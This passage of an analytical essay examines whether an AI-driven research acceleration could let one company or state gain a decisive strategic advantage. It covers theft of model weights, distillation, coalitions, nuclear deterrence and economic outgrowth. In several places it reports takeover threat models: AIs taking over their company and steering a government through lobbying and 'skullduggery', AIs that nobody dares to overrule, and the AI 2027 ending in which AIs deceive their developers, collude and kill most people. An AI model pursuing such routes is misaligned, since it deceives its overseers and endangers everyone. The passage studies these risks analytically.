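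The gap can last much longer than the lead that produced it. A three-month lead gives the leader at least a tenfold gap for 11 months, because the leader keeps advancing while the rival repeats its earlier progress. But a hundredfold gap in the 12-month acceleration would take a lead of at least four months, so if a decisive action needed a gap that large, the same leader would never have it. If the acceleration took only four months, the leader would reach a hundredfold gap but have less time to use it.

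Real progress is unlikely to be even. The gap at any moment is the progress the leader has made over a period as long as its lead, so the largest gap would be larger than if progress were steady. If four of the six orders of magnitude came in the last three months, a three-month lead would give a 10,000-fold gap at the end. If progress jumped to a fast pace and then slowed, as in the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the gap would be largest near the beginning. The leader's advantage might then peak before it was sure that an acceleration had begun.

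A ceiling on software progress matters mainly for actors with long leads. Suppose progress runs at the same half an order of magnitude a month but stops after three orders of magnitude, in month 6. The 12-month lead then gives a thousandfold gap instead of a millionfold one. The three-month lead still gives a 32-fold gap, but the gap stays above tenfold for only five months instead of 11. In both cases the follower catches up without getting any faster, because the leader can't improve further until better chips or new factories arrive.

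The least realistic assumption may be that the rival follows an identical path. Part of a lead in chips can turn into a lead in time once AI does the research. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, with λ at 0.6, a project with half as many chips improves its software about two thirds as fast, because it can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. A rival that starts three months late with half the leader's chips would reach the end of the 12-month path in month 21, instead of month 15 with equal chips. The software gap would peak at about a thousandfold instead of 32-fold, and the lead would grow from three months to nine.

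By the same arithmetic, the leader can also lose its lead. A rival that starts three months late with twice as many chips improves its software about one and a half times as fast. The leader's software is never more than 32 times as efficient as the rival's, and the rival's software overtakes it in the ninth month. If the extra chips are also counted, the rival would be ahead in effective compute about a month earlier. The original leader would be behind for most of the acceleration's last four months.

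## Whether rivals could catch up by copying, buying or combining

A rival that can't match the leader's research may still be able to catch up by stealing the leader's AI, training its own on that AI's answers, hiring away the leader's staff, or teaming up with other laggards. The fourth premise fails if any of these methods closes the gap before the leader can use its advantage. If the acceleration lasts only months, much depends on how quickly each method works.

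Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks would not keep pace with research. He expected successful spying to become only slightly more common, because it would still depend on human institutions and much the same internet. AI might make spying easier or harder. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb.

If spies copy the leader's AI once a year on average, at random times, they have a 63% chance of getting at least one copy during a 12-month acceleration, but only a 28% chance during a four-month one. A copy stolen during the acceleration would be worth more than one stolen today, though, because it would contain all the leader's progress up to that point.

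The Soviet example is also a better guide to stolen ideas than to stolen software. Spies could tell Soviet physicists what to build, but the physicists still needed reactors and plutonium. A thief with enough chips can put a stolen AI to work almost immediately.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without training it. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how to protect weights in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, reports 38 distinct ways to attack them. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's standard rules out this basic weakness at the second of its five security levels.

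The most capable thieves are states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up report for RAND, describes a standard operation by a leading cyber power as about 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. The top states can run more than 100 of these a year. A top-priority operation might involve 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. A state that started planning only when it noticed the acceleration might well be too late, but spies already in place could act much sooner.

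A rival's progress after stealing the leader's weights depends on its chips. In the steady 12-month acceleration from the previous section, the leader's software improves by half an order of magnitude a month. If a rival steals the weights in month 6 and has them running in month 7, the leader's software is by then about three times as good as the stolen copy. The table shows the leader's advantage four months later if both sides keep improving the software and no more thefts occur.

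| Thief's chips compared with the leader's | Thief's pace compared with the leader's | Leader's software advantage in month 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3-fold |
| 50% | 66% | 15-fold |
| 10% | 25% | 100-fold |
| 1% | 6% | 240-fold |

The theft still helps a lot, because a rival that started three months late with a tenth of the chips and stole nothing would be about 30,000-fold behind by month 11. But a rival with so few chips couldn't keep up after a single theft, and it could run only a tenth as many copies of the AI as the leader. Stolen weights would be most useful to such a rival for tasks that need few copies, such as planning a cyberattack.

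### Leaked ideas and people who move

A stolen idea can help with every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival still working at that pace would therefore save about eight months by stealing an idea that halves the computing power needed again. In the 12-month acceleration, the leader makes the same gain in 18 days. A rival that had also begun to accelerate might save only a few weeks by stealing the idea.

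Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. Participants in a RAND workshop thought that even the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study's 20 experts worried most about human spying and careless talk. They considered former employees a feasible source of secrets even for an amateur with a budget of $1,000. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

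People who change jobs take with them only what they knew on their last day. If an engineer takes three months to move and become useful to the new employer, the leader will have improved its software about 32-fold by then. The engineer may also understand little of what the leader's AI has discovered. Leaks through staff should therefore matter less once AI does most of the research, as Kokotajlo expected.

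But automation might give rivals a faster way to copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could reveal secrets to staff who aren't supposed to see them. A spy with access to such an assistant might get a summary of several months' research in an afternoon. Such leaks could speed up along with research, because the AI that makes the discoveries can also explain them.

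Rivals can also find the same ideas themselves. According to RAND, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may give one for years. Rediscovery is research, so whatever speeds up a rival's research speeds up rediscovery too. It's also easier when outsiders can see what the leader has achieved. For example, rivals could tell that OpenAI's models had begun to reason step by step, but a subtle training trick might leave no visible trace.

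The strictest protection for ideas would require sealed sites, government-style vetting, a ban on remote work and perhaps living quarters for researchers. These measures would slow human research considerably, partly because researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects. They might slow research less once AI did most of the work inside a data centre. But secure sites and vetting programmes can take years to set up, so a leader would have to start long before the acceleration.

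### Training on a rival's outputs

The best-documented copying of 2025 and 2026 was done by distillation, which does not require stealing a model's weights. A developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

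Distillation can start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, banning accounts did little to stop the campaigns because new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours.

More accusations followed. In June, Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies and said the campaigns had begun by late 2024, MeriTalk reported. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

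The Chinese government calls the American claims unfounded and says distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in restricting these competitors, and outsiders can't check most of their evidence. More recently, anonymous sources have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* notes that nobody has published technical records to support this claim. If it is true, the two companies copied some of a leading model's abilities within a few months of its release.

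It's also unclear how much the technique helps. Chinese models remained about half a year behind American ones during the alleged campaigns, though they might have been further behind without them. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, doubted that the abilities of distilled models would last. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. According to IBTimes UK, this reportedly led the Chinese companies to target OpenAI instead. Followers can therefore copy whichever strong model is least protected, which may keep them close to the runner-up even if they can't copy the leader.

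Buying records of other people's conversations with a model is harder to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought such records, which come from legitimate accounts. It also mentions a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, to generate some of its early training data, which would mean that American companies learn from Chinese models too.

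A leader can prevent nearly all distillation by not letting outsiders use its best model. Anthropic says the campaigns it found targeted generally available models, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Distillation therefore works best in the gradual phase, when companies compete for customers and release new models quickly. It would work badly against a leader that kept its newest models to itself during the acceleration.

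### Who holds the chips

Chips are the hardest advantage to copy. Forethought expects the owners of existing chips and algorithms to control a software intelligence explosion, and notes that most AI computing power is in the United States. If the world's stock of AI chips takes about a year to double, as Forethought estimated, it would grow by only about 26% during a four-month acceleration. A rival that bought every new chip in that time would gain about a fifth of the world's total.

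Export controls therefore have most of their effect before the acceleration. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China reduce the stock that Chinese companies will have when the acceleration begins, but tightening the rules halfway through would do little except make it harder to rent chips abroad. Anthropic argues that distillation helps Chinese companies get around the controls, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

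DeepSeek's success suggests that good ideas can partly make up for a shortage of chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, its 2024 and 2025 models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power. But DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

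The leader may not own all the chips it uses. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to a computing partnership with SpaceX, which also develops the rival Grok models. A supplier that noticed its customer pulling far ahead could refuse to renew the contract or demand a share of the results.

The leader also has to divide its chips between research, customers and any decisive action. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses half for research and half to serve customers. Using the same relation between chips and research speed as in the table above, a rival with 60,000 chips, all in research, would improve its software about 12% faster than the leader. If the leader stopped serving customers and moved those chips to research, its research would become 52% faster. Setting aside a quarter of all its chips to prepare a decisive action would then slow its research by 16%. The company with the most chips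 may therefore have to choose between staying ahead and using its lead.

### Revenue or secrecy

Selling AI brings in money for more chips, while keeping it private protects secrets and frees chips for research. One objection to Kokotajlo's scenario is that a company that sells nothing will fall behind competitors that reinvest their profits. If the company's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could also become dominant just by selling its products.

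Kokotajlo replied that a leader wouldn't have to do without revenue for long. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could support it for about five years. At the time, DeepMind was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year and had never made a profit.

A rough calculation supports him if the acceleration is short. Suppose two companies start with equal numbers of chips. The first uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research, and earns enough to double its number of chips every year. The second uses all its chips for research and never buys more. The second company's research is 52% faster at the start. The first matches its speed after one year and its total progress after almost two. If software progress also speeds itself up, the second company's early lead is worth even more.

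The calculation assumes that someone will keep funding the second company. That is a much bigger assumption than in 2019 because, according to Tom's Hardware, leading American companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. If AI made the rest of the economy grow rapidly, investors who could afford to fund the leader one year might be unable to match its rivals' revenue the next. A government could keep up more easily because it can tax that growth. Kokotajlo expected some of the leading companies to attract huge investments or be nationalised.

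Secrecy also makes it harder to raise money. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo lists being known as the leader as an advantage, because it attracts talent and investment. To attract investment this way, a company has to give investors evidence that it's ahead. It could share results without explaining how it achieved them, but rivals who saw the results would still learn what is possible.

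A company could sell its best models in the gradual phase, when it has time to spend the revenue on chips, and keep them private once the acceleration begins. It could also keep selling older models while using newer ones for research. If the public models are six months old, rivals who distill them can copy only what the leader had six months ago. Serving the older models would still take chips away from research, though, and customers may leave if a competitor offers something better.

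### Coalitions of laggards

Rivals too weak to catch the leader alone might catch it together. Suppose five companies each have half the leader's chips and begin the 12-month acceleration three months late. If they merge in month 6, they have two and a half times as many chips as the leader and improve their software about 1.7 times as fast. They overtake the leader about halfway through month 12, just before it finishes. If the merger takes until month 9, the leader finishes about seven weeks before they do.

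Kokotajlo thought a coalition to share AI research would be harder to form than a trade bloc. In his view, AI progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face, whereas an economy depends on millions of people doing different things. This argument weakens once AI does most of the research. A coalition's members could fairly quickly copy the best member's software to all their data centres and run it there. Agreeing on who controls the result would probably take longer, especially if the members were governments that didn't trust one another.

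A coalition would also have to keep its own secrets. Otherwise the leader could add the coalition's discoveries to its own, and the coalition would have many more people and companies to spy on than the leader would. The members could instead cut off the leader's supplies. Forethought notes that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands play large roles in making chips. If they refused to supply the leader, it would matter a great deal if continued progress required new chips, but little if better software on existing chips was enough for the acceleration.

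A coalition that overtakes the leader may get a window of its own. Kokotajlo made this point in 2019, arguing that a successful coalition is just another project, controlled by only a few people even if it represents many countries. In a comment quoted in Kokotajlo's later review, Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a single company could get so far ahead.

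Mergers could even create a window for decisive action. The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so a 12-month acceleration might not put any of them far enough ahead of the others to act decisively. If the US government combined them into one project, the project's closest rival would probably be in China, around half a year behind and with fewer advanced chips.

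## When a capability gap becomes decisive

A leader whose software is a hundred times as efficient as its rivals' can run more and better AI workers, but those workers exist only inside data centres. To stop anyone else from building catastrophic AI, the leader has to turn the gap into power over laboratories, armies and governments. The fifth premise is that the late acceleration would produce a gap large enough for this. Gaining that power is easiest if everyone else has to resist without advanced AI, but even then some kinds of power take years to build.

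### How much advantage an action needs

The highest threshold is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is enough for complete world domination. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a lower one, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could do serious damage worldwide and kill at least ten million people. He had in mind AI systems that turn against people, but a state or company could also hold such an advantage.

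A decisive action fits neither definition, because it requires more than a major advantage but less than world domination. Nuclear powers already have a major advantage since, as Sotala notes, whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. But no nuclear power can make all the others close their AI laboratories. To enforce a ban on dangerous AI projects, a leader would have to find them, stop them, keep them from restarting, and deter or survive any retaliation, but it would not need to control other countries' taxes, schools or borders.

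The difficulty of enforcing a ban on catastrophic AI depends partly on how many projects the leader has to find. If only a dozen huge data centres could train such AI, the leader could watch them by satellite. But if software became a thousand times as efficient, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need only 100, which would fit in a small room. The acceleration that gives the leader its lead could therefore make a ban harder to enforce once others steal or rediscover the better software.

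The capability gap a leader needs also depends on how much harm it is willing to do. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI indifferent to human life might need only a small edge in one crucial skill, especially if attack is easier than defence. An AI that wanted to spare people would need subtler methods and more ability. A government or company trying to prevent a catastrophe would presumably also want to spare people, and it relies on power stations and suppliers that an indiscriminate attack might destroy.

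An actor might move before its advantage is large enough to make success likely. Sotala points out that if two AIs could each win after enough preparation, each has a reason to act before the other does. Suppose a leader has a 30% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in six months, but a rival has a 60% chance of acting first and ruining the plan. Waiting gives the leader only a 24% chance of success, so acting now is the better choice, even though it will probably fail.

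### What has to happen outside the computer

New weapons are the most obvious way to turn better AI into power, but AI speeds up designing them far more than testing them, building them in quantity or training people to use them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compresses the past century into ten years, so that only three months separate the launch of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. The real project spent much of its three years building enormous plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, and better physicists could have sped up that work only so much. Forethought likewise expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments.

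Some military improvements need no factories. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of intelligence analysis in a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. An AI that could analyse them all might quickly improve the country's military position without other states noticing. A network of underwater sensors or a large missile defence would take much longer to build, and rivals would see the construction.

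Cyber operations can also be quick, because an attacker with access to the target's networks doesn't have to build much. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's observations that attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do, and that a defender has to succeed every time because an attacker needs only one success. But a leader enforcing a ban is in the defender's position, because it has to shut down every dangerous project and its rivals need only one to survive. Victims can also restore their backups and replace damaged machines, so an attack may delay a project without ending it.

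Economic growth is slower because it depends on physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots. Forethought estimates that the stock of capital would double in about a year once AI could do all human work. At that rate, it would grow by only 19% in three months.

Influence over an existing government could take effect quickly or slowly. A president can sign an order in a day, but a law may take years, and officials have to be willing to carry out either.

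Suppose a leader's window opens on day 0 and closes on day 90. The durations below are hypothetical, and each route starts on day 0.

| Route | Planning and design | Work outside the computer | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation against rival projects | 10 days | 40 days to get into their networks | Day 50 |
| Government order to halt domestic rivals | 10 days | 60 days to persuade officials and carry it out | Day 70 |
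| Doubling industrial capacity | 30 days | 365 days of construction | Day 395 |
| New missile defence | 30 days | 90 days of tests, 600 days of construction | Day 720 |

Instant planning and design would cut only 30 days from the 720 needed for the missile defence. The government order and the cyber operation fit inside the window but achieve less, because the order doesn't reach projects abroad and the cyber operation may not keep rivals from starting again.

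A quick action could still give the leader more time for a slower one. If the cyber operation set every rival back by four months, the window would close on day 210 instead of day 90. The leader would need six such operations to keep it open until the missile defence was ready, and after the first, its rivals would be on guard and perhaps preparing to retaliate.

### The test of nuclear deterrence

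Retaliation matters most if the rival has nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far stronger. The United States still can't force Russia to give way on matters such as its territory or the survival of its government, because Russia can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

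Whether deterrence protects an AI programme depends on how much the government values the programme. A government that saw AI as one industry among many might close a few data centres to avoid a nuclear crisis. If it believed that whoever led in AI would rule the world, it might treat losing its programme as a threat to its survival. Belief in the fifth premise could therefore make it harder to impose a ban by threats.

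That belief could also start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack while it still had one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, distinguishes two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome deterrence and do as it liked with its rivals. Subnuclear dominance might be enough to enforce a ban against countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed protectors. A leader that wanted to force China or the United States to stop would probably need something close to a strategic monopoly.

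To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles. Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. Winter-Levy notes that an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that radar hardly works through seawater, and that nuclear submarines are quiet enough to collide with each other by accident. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

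Missile launchers on trucks look more vulnerable, because finding them mostly means searching images. AI could learn to recognise them from pictures of military parades and greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search. The defender could respond with decoys, netting over roads, and faster trucks. None of these requires advanced AI, so a state far behind in AI could still make an attacker less certain of success.

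Disabling command networks might be more feasible than finding every weapon. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, but the networks linking leaders to their weapons are more exposed to cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that large numbers of autonomous weapons might disable command systems, or the nuclear weapons themselves, very quickly.

A disarming strike requires extremely reliable systems. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have only a 33% chance of destroying all 110. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need about 99.95% reliability against each target. It also couldn't rehearse the attack against the real arsenal, so it would have to trust a reliability estimate that had never been tested under real conditions.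 Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble looks worthwhile. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when the value of victory is:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the attacker's loss from the strike itself. If I is zero, an attacker that considers retaliation 100 times as bad as victory is good needs about a 99% chance of success, while one that considers them equally important needs only 50%. Whether an attacker needs near certainty therefore depends on its values. A reader of KatjaGrace's summary observed that the United States would probably have refused a 50% chance of destruction in exchange for a 50% chance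 of ruling the world, but an AI might accept it.

The formula also assumes that waiting is safe. A leader that expected a rival to build catastrophic AI within months might consider waiting unsafe and act despite worse odds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this is how an AI race differs from a nuclear standoff. But its model assumes the main point in dispute, that the first state with human-level AI will completely dominate the second, with no credible threat of retaliation.

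AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is less confident that deterrence would hold. It agrees that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, because attackers don't know where all the launchers and submarines are and can't destroy missile silos quickly and precisely enough, but better technology could change this. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* adds that with good missile defence, the attacker's strike wouldn't have to be perfect.

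That would help, but perhaps not enough. If one submarine survived and fired 200 warheads, a defence that stopped 90% would still let 20 through. Pimpale's scenario also requires the attacker to build these systems and deploy them at scale, which gives rivals time to respond.

A fast takeoff helps the attacker if its AI improves faster than rivals can hide or protect their weapons. Winter-Levy accepts that such a takeoff could open dangerous windows, especially if the attacker needed only better analysis of data it already had. He still expects the attacker's own institutions to slow it down, because it would have to test new systems, revise its military plans and rehearse thousands of steps. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly judges that a disarming strike is possible with a large technological lead, but not certain enough to succeed to justify the risk.

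The same essay describes a less direct approach, in which the leader either weakens its rival through many small steps, none worth a nuclear war, or persuades it not to retaliate. This might let the leader enforce a ban without a disarming strike. But the rival would have to accept each step, and many small steps may not fit into a three-month window.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output. When all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes don't change. Once AI and robots can do all the work, though, a country can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output, so larger economies may grow faster. Forethought illustrates this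 with the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant, so the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, Y. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and annual growth of 5%, while everyone else together starts with 40% and growth of 3.3%. The leader's share rises to 67% after ten years, 86% after 18 years and 98% a few months before year 20. In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite at year 20, so real growth would have to depart from it before then.

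The leader needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

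No country can produce everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines and skills from several countries, and the United States would struggle to replace the Dutch manufacturer ASML. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A country that expected its economy to double every year might accept that loss to gain dominance later, or cut its trade ties gradually. But a leader that needed new chips within a three-month window would have no time to rebuild the supply chain.

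Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by helping foreign manufacturers than by refusing to deal with them. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by many competing companies. Forethought thinks a tightly coordinated country or bloc might be able to block them, but isn't sure that any would try.

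A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying once AI has replaced the people who know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Avoiding both would be hard, because rivals would have years to see the new factories and decide whether to intervene.

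*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models competition between a leading and a following economy. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which the leader's initial advantage lasted between three months and two years. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The share ranged from 39% with a three-month advantage and slow investment to 62% with a two-year advantage and fast investment.

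These shares depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. One parameter, which Sytsma drew at random from −0.30 to 0.50, determined whether a lead in AI technology would shrink or reinforce itself. Any value above zero made the lead reinforce itself, so the choice of range put more than 60% of the runs in that group, and those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The model also omits alliances and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour.

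When technological leads reinforced themselves, they took about ten years on average to grow into a hundredfold gap. A short lead in AI might therefore grow into economic dominance, but the leader would have to go unstopped for much longer than its original lead.

Resources in space could make an economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after others copied its technology. Forethought thinks it unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources. If it couldn't, expansion into space would preserve its dominance without increasing it.

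Economic size also doesn't guarantee that a country gets its way. A rival with a much smaller economy could use nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which is a problem for one reader's suggestion, in the discussion of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that controlling more than half of world output would be enough to take over the world by military force. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. But in those wars it was trying to decide how a country would be governed, which may be much harder than closing a few large data centres.

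### Company or state

Who could use these routes depends partly on what drives the acceleration. Forethought considers who would hold power if better software alone could drive it, if it also required better chip technology, and if it required more chip factories as well.

| What drives progress | Who has power | Countries most involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | United States |
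| Software and chip technology | The same owners, plus chip suppliers indirectly | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | The same groups, plus owners of mines, power stations and factories | United States and allies, China, Gulf states and many others |

AI progress through software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company. If progress requires many new factories, power would be more widely distributed. China and Saudi Arabia might then do well, because they have fewer obstacles to rapid construction.

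A software explosion would therefore favour the quickest ways to use a capability gap, such as cyber operations and better analysis of intelligence already collected. It could give one company an enormous lead in AI capability while leaving the world's factories and armies much as they were. To turn that lead into new weapons or economic dominance, the company would need the industrial base that others own.

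Forethought considers how a company with a monopoly on the best AI might overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of physical capital. In its generous example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before others catch up. Its capital would grow to $512 trillion in that time if it doubled every month, but only to about $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year. Forethought thinks monthly doubling is unlikely immediately after AI reaches human level, though more plausible after a software intelligence explosion.

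Christiano doubted that an economically dominant company could seize anyone else's assets, because he thought governments would probably seize the company's assets first. He accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war. In the discussion below KatjaGrace's summary, he said a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if one type of resource it held, such as the ability to do AI research, suddenly became far more important than any other. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

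The late acceleration could be such a revaluation, but the government could still seize the company's data centres. If it did, the lead would pass to a state, which is the case Christiano conceded.

Kokotajlo replied that a company doesn't have to fight its government if it can gain control of it, and he thinks small groups often gain control of much larger ones. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he suggests that the company could gain control through AI-aided lobbying and activism, along with "some skullduggery". He usually imagines that AIs the company built or bought have already taken over the company.

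Kokotajlo's side favours the example of the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men under Cortés, and later under Pizarro, defeated empires of millions. Other readers of KatjaGrace's summary objected that the Spaniards had help from local rebels and from diseases to which they were immune. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions. The conquests show that a small group can win by exploiting divisions in a larger society, but not that better technology would have been enough without the allies and the diseases.

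Even if the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, KatjaGrace noted, it would have been hard for any small group within the Manhattan Project to do so. The scientists who understood the bomb didn't command the air force that carried it. An AI company might be in a stronger position if the government relied on the company's systems for government work. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but nobody dares to go against its advice because it has never been wrong.

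A government would probably take years to become that dependent. But a company could build up this dependence during the gradual phase by selling AI to ministries and armed forces. If it then pulled ahead, much of the dependence would already be in place when its three-month window began.

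## Whether AI spread in the gradual phase raises the bar

During a gradual phase lasting several years, the leader's opponents would get capable AI too. By the time the leader's progress accelerated, rival armies would have AI to analyse intelligence, banks would have AI to check their software, and governments would have AI advisers. According to the diffusion argument, an advantage that would be decisive against today's world might not be enough against a world equipped with this AI.

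Christiano (2018) relied on this picture in *Takeoff speeds* when he doubted that one project would stand out. He argued that AI slightly worse than the best would give its owners almost the same military capabilities as the best AI.

On the hybrid view, this picture holds until the late acceleration starts. After that, everyone else's AI may be much worse than the leader's. The diffusion argument then depends on how well a world with good AI can resist an actor with far better AI.

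### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50% faster. By September 2027, AI does nearly all the research, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. In July 2027, other American companies release AI almost as good as the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds with a cheaper, weaker version of its current model. In August, the leading Chinese company is two months behind, even though it has stolen one of OpenBrain's earlier models. Its AI makes research 10 times as fast, while OpenBrain's makes it 25 times as fast.

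In the worse of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain wrongly believes that its AI shares its goals, and the American and Chinese AIs eventually work together against humanity. In mid-2030, the AI in control kills almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the leading AI in this scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, ultraviolet lamps and air filters in buildings.

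Buterin guessed that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it 18-fold. Patients who would otherwise each infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

He argues that a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war cleanly. Partial failure would also be a serious problem for a leader trying to end all dangerous AI projects. Against a leader that wanted to spare people, though, protecting computers and officials' judgement would matter more than air filters.

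Buterin sets three conditions for the defences to work. Local authorities must run at least some of the world's physical security without depending on the leading AI. That AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. To resist a highly persuasive AI, he suggests giving politicians and officials slightly weaker AIs of their own to analyse what the stronger one tells them.

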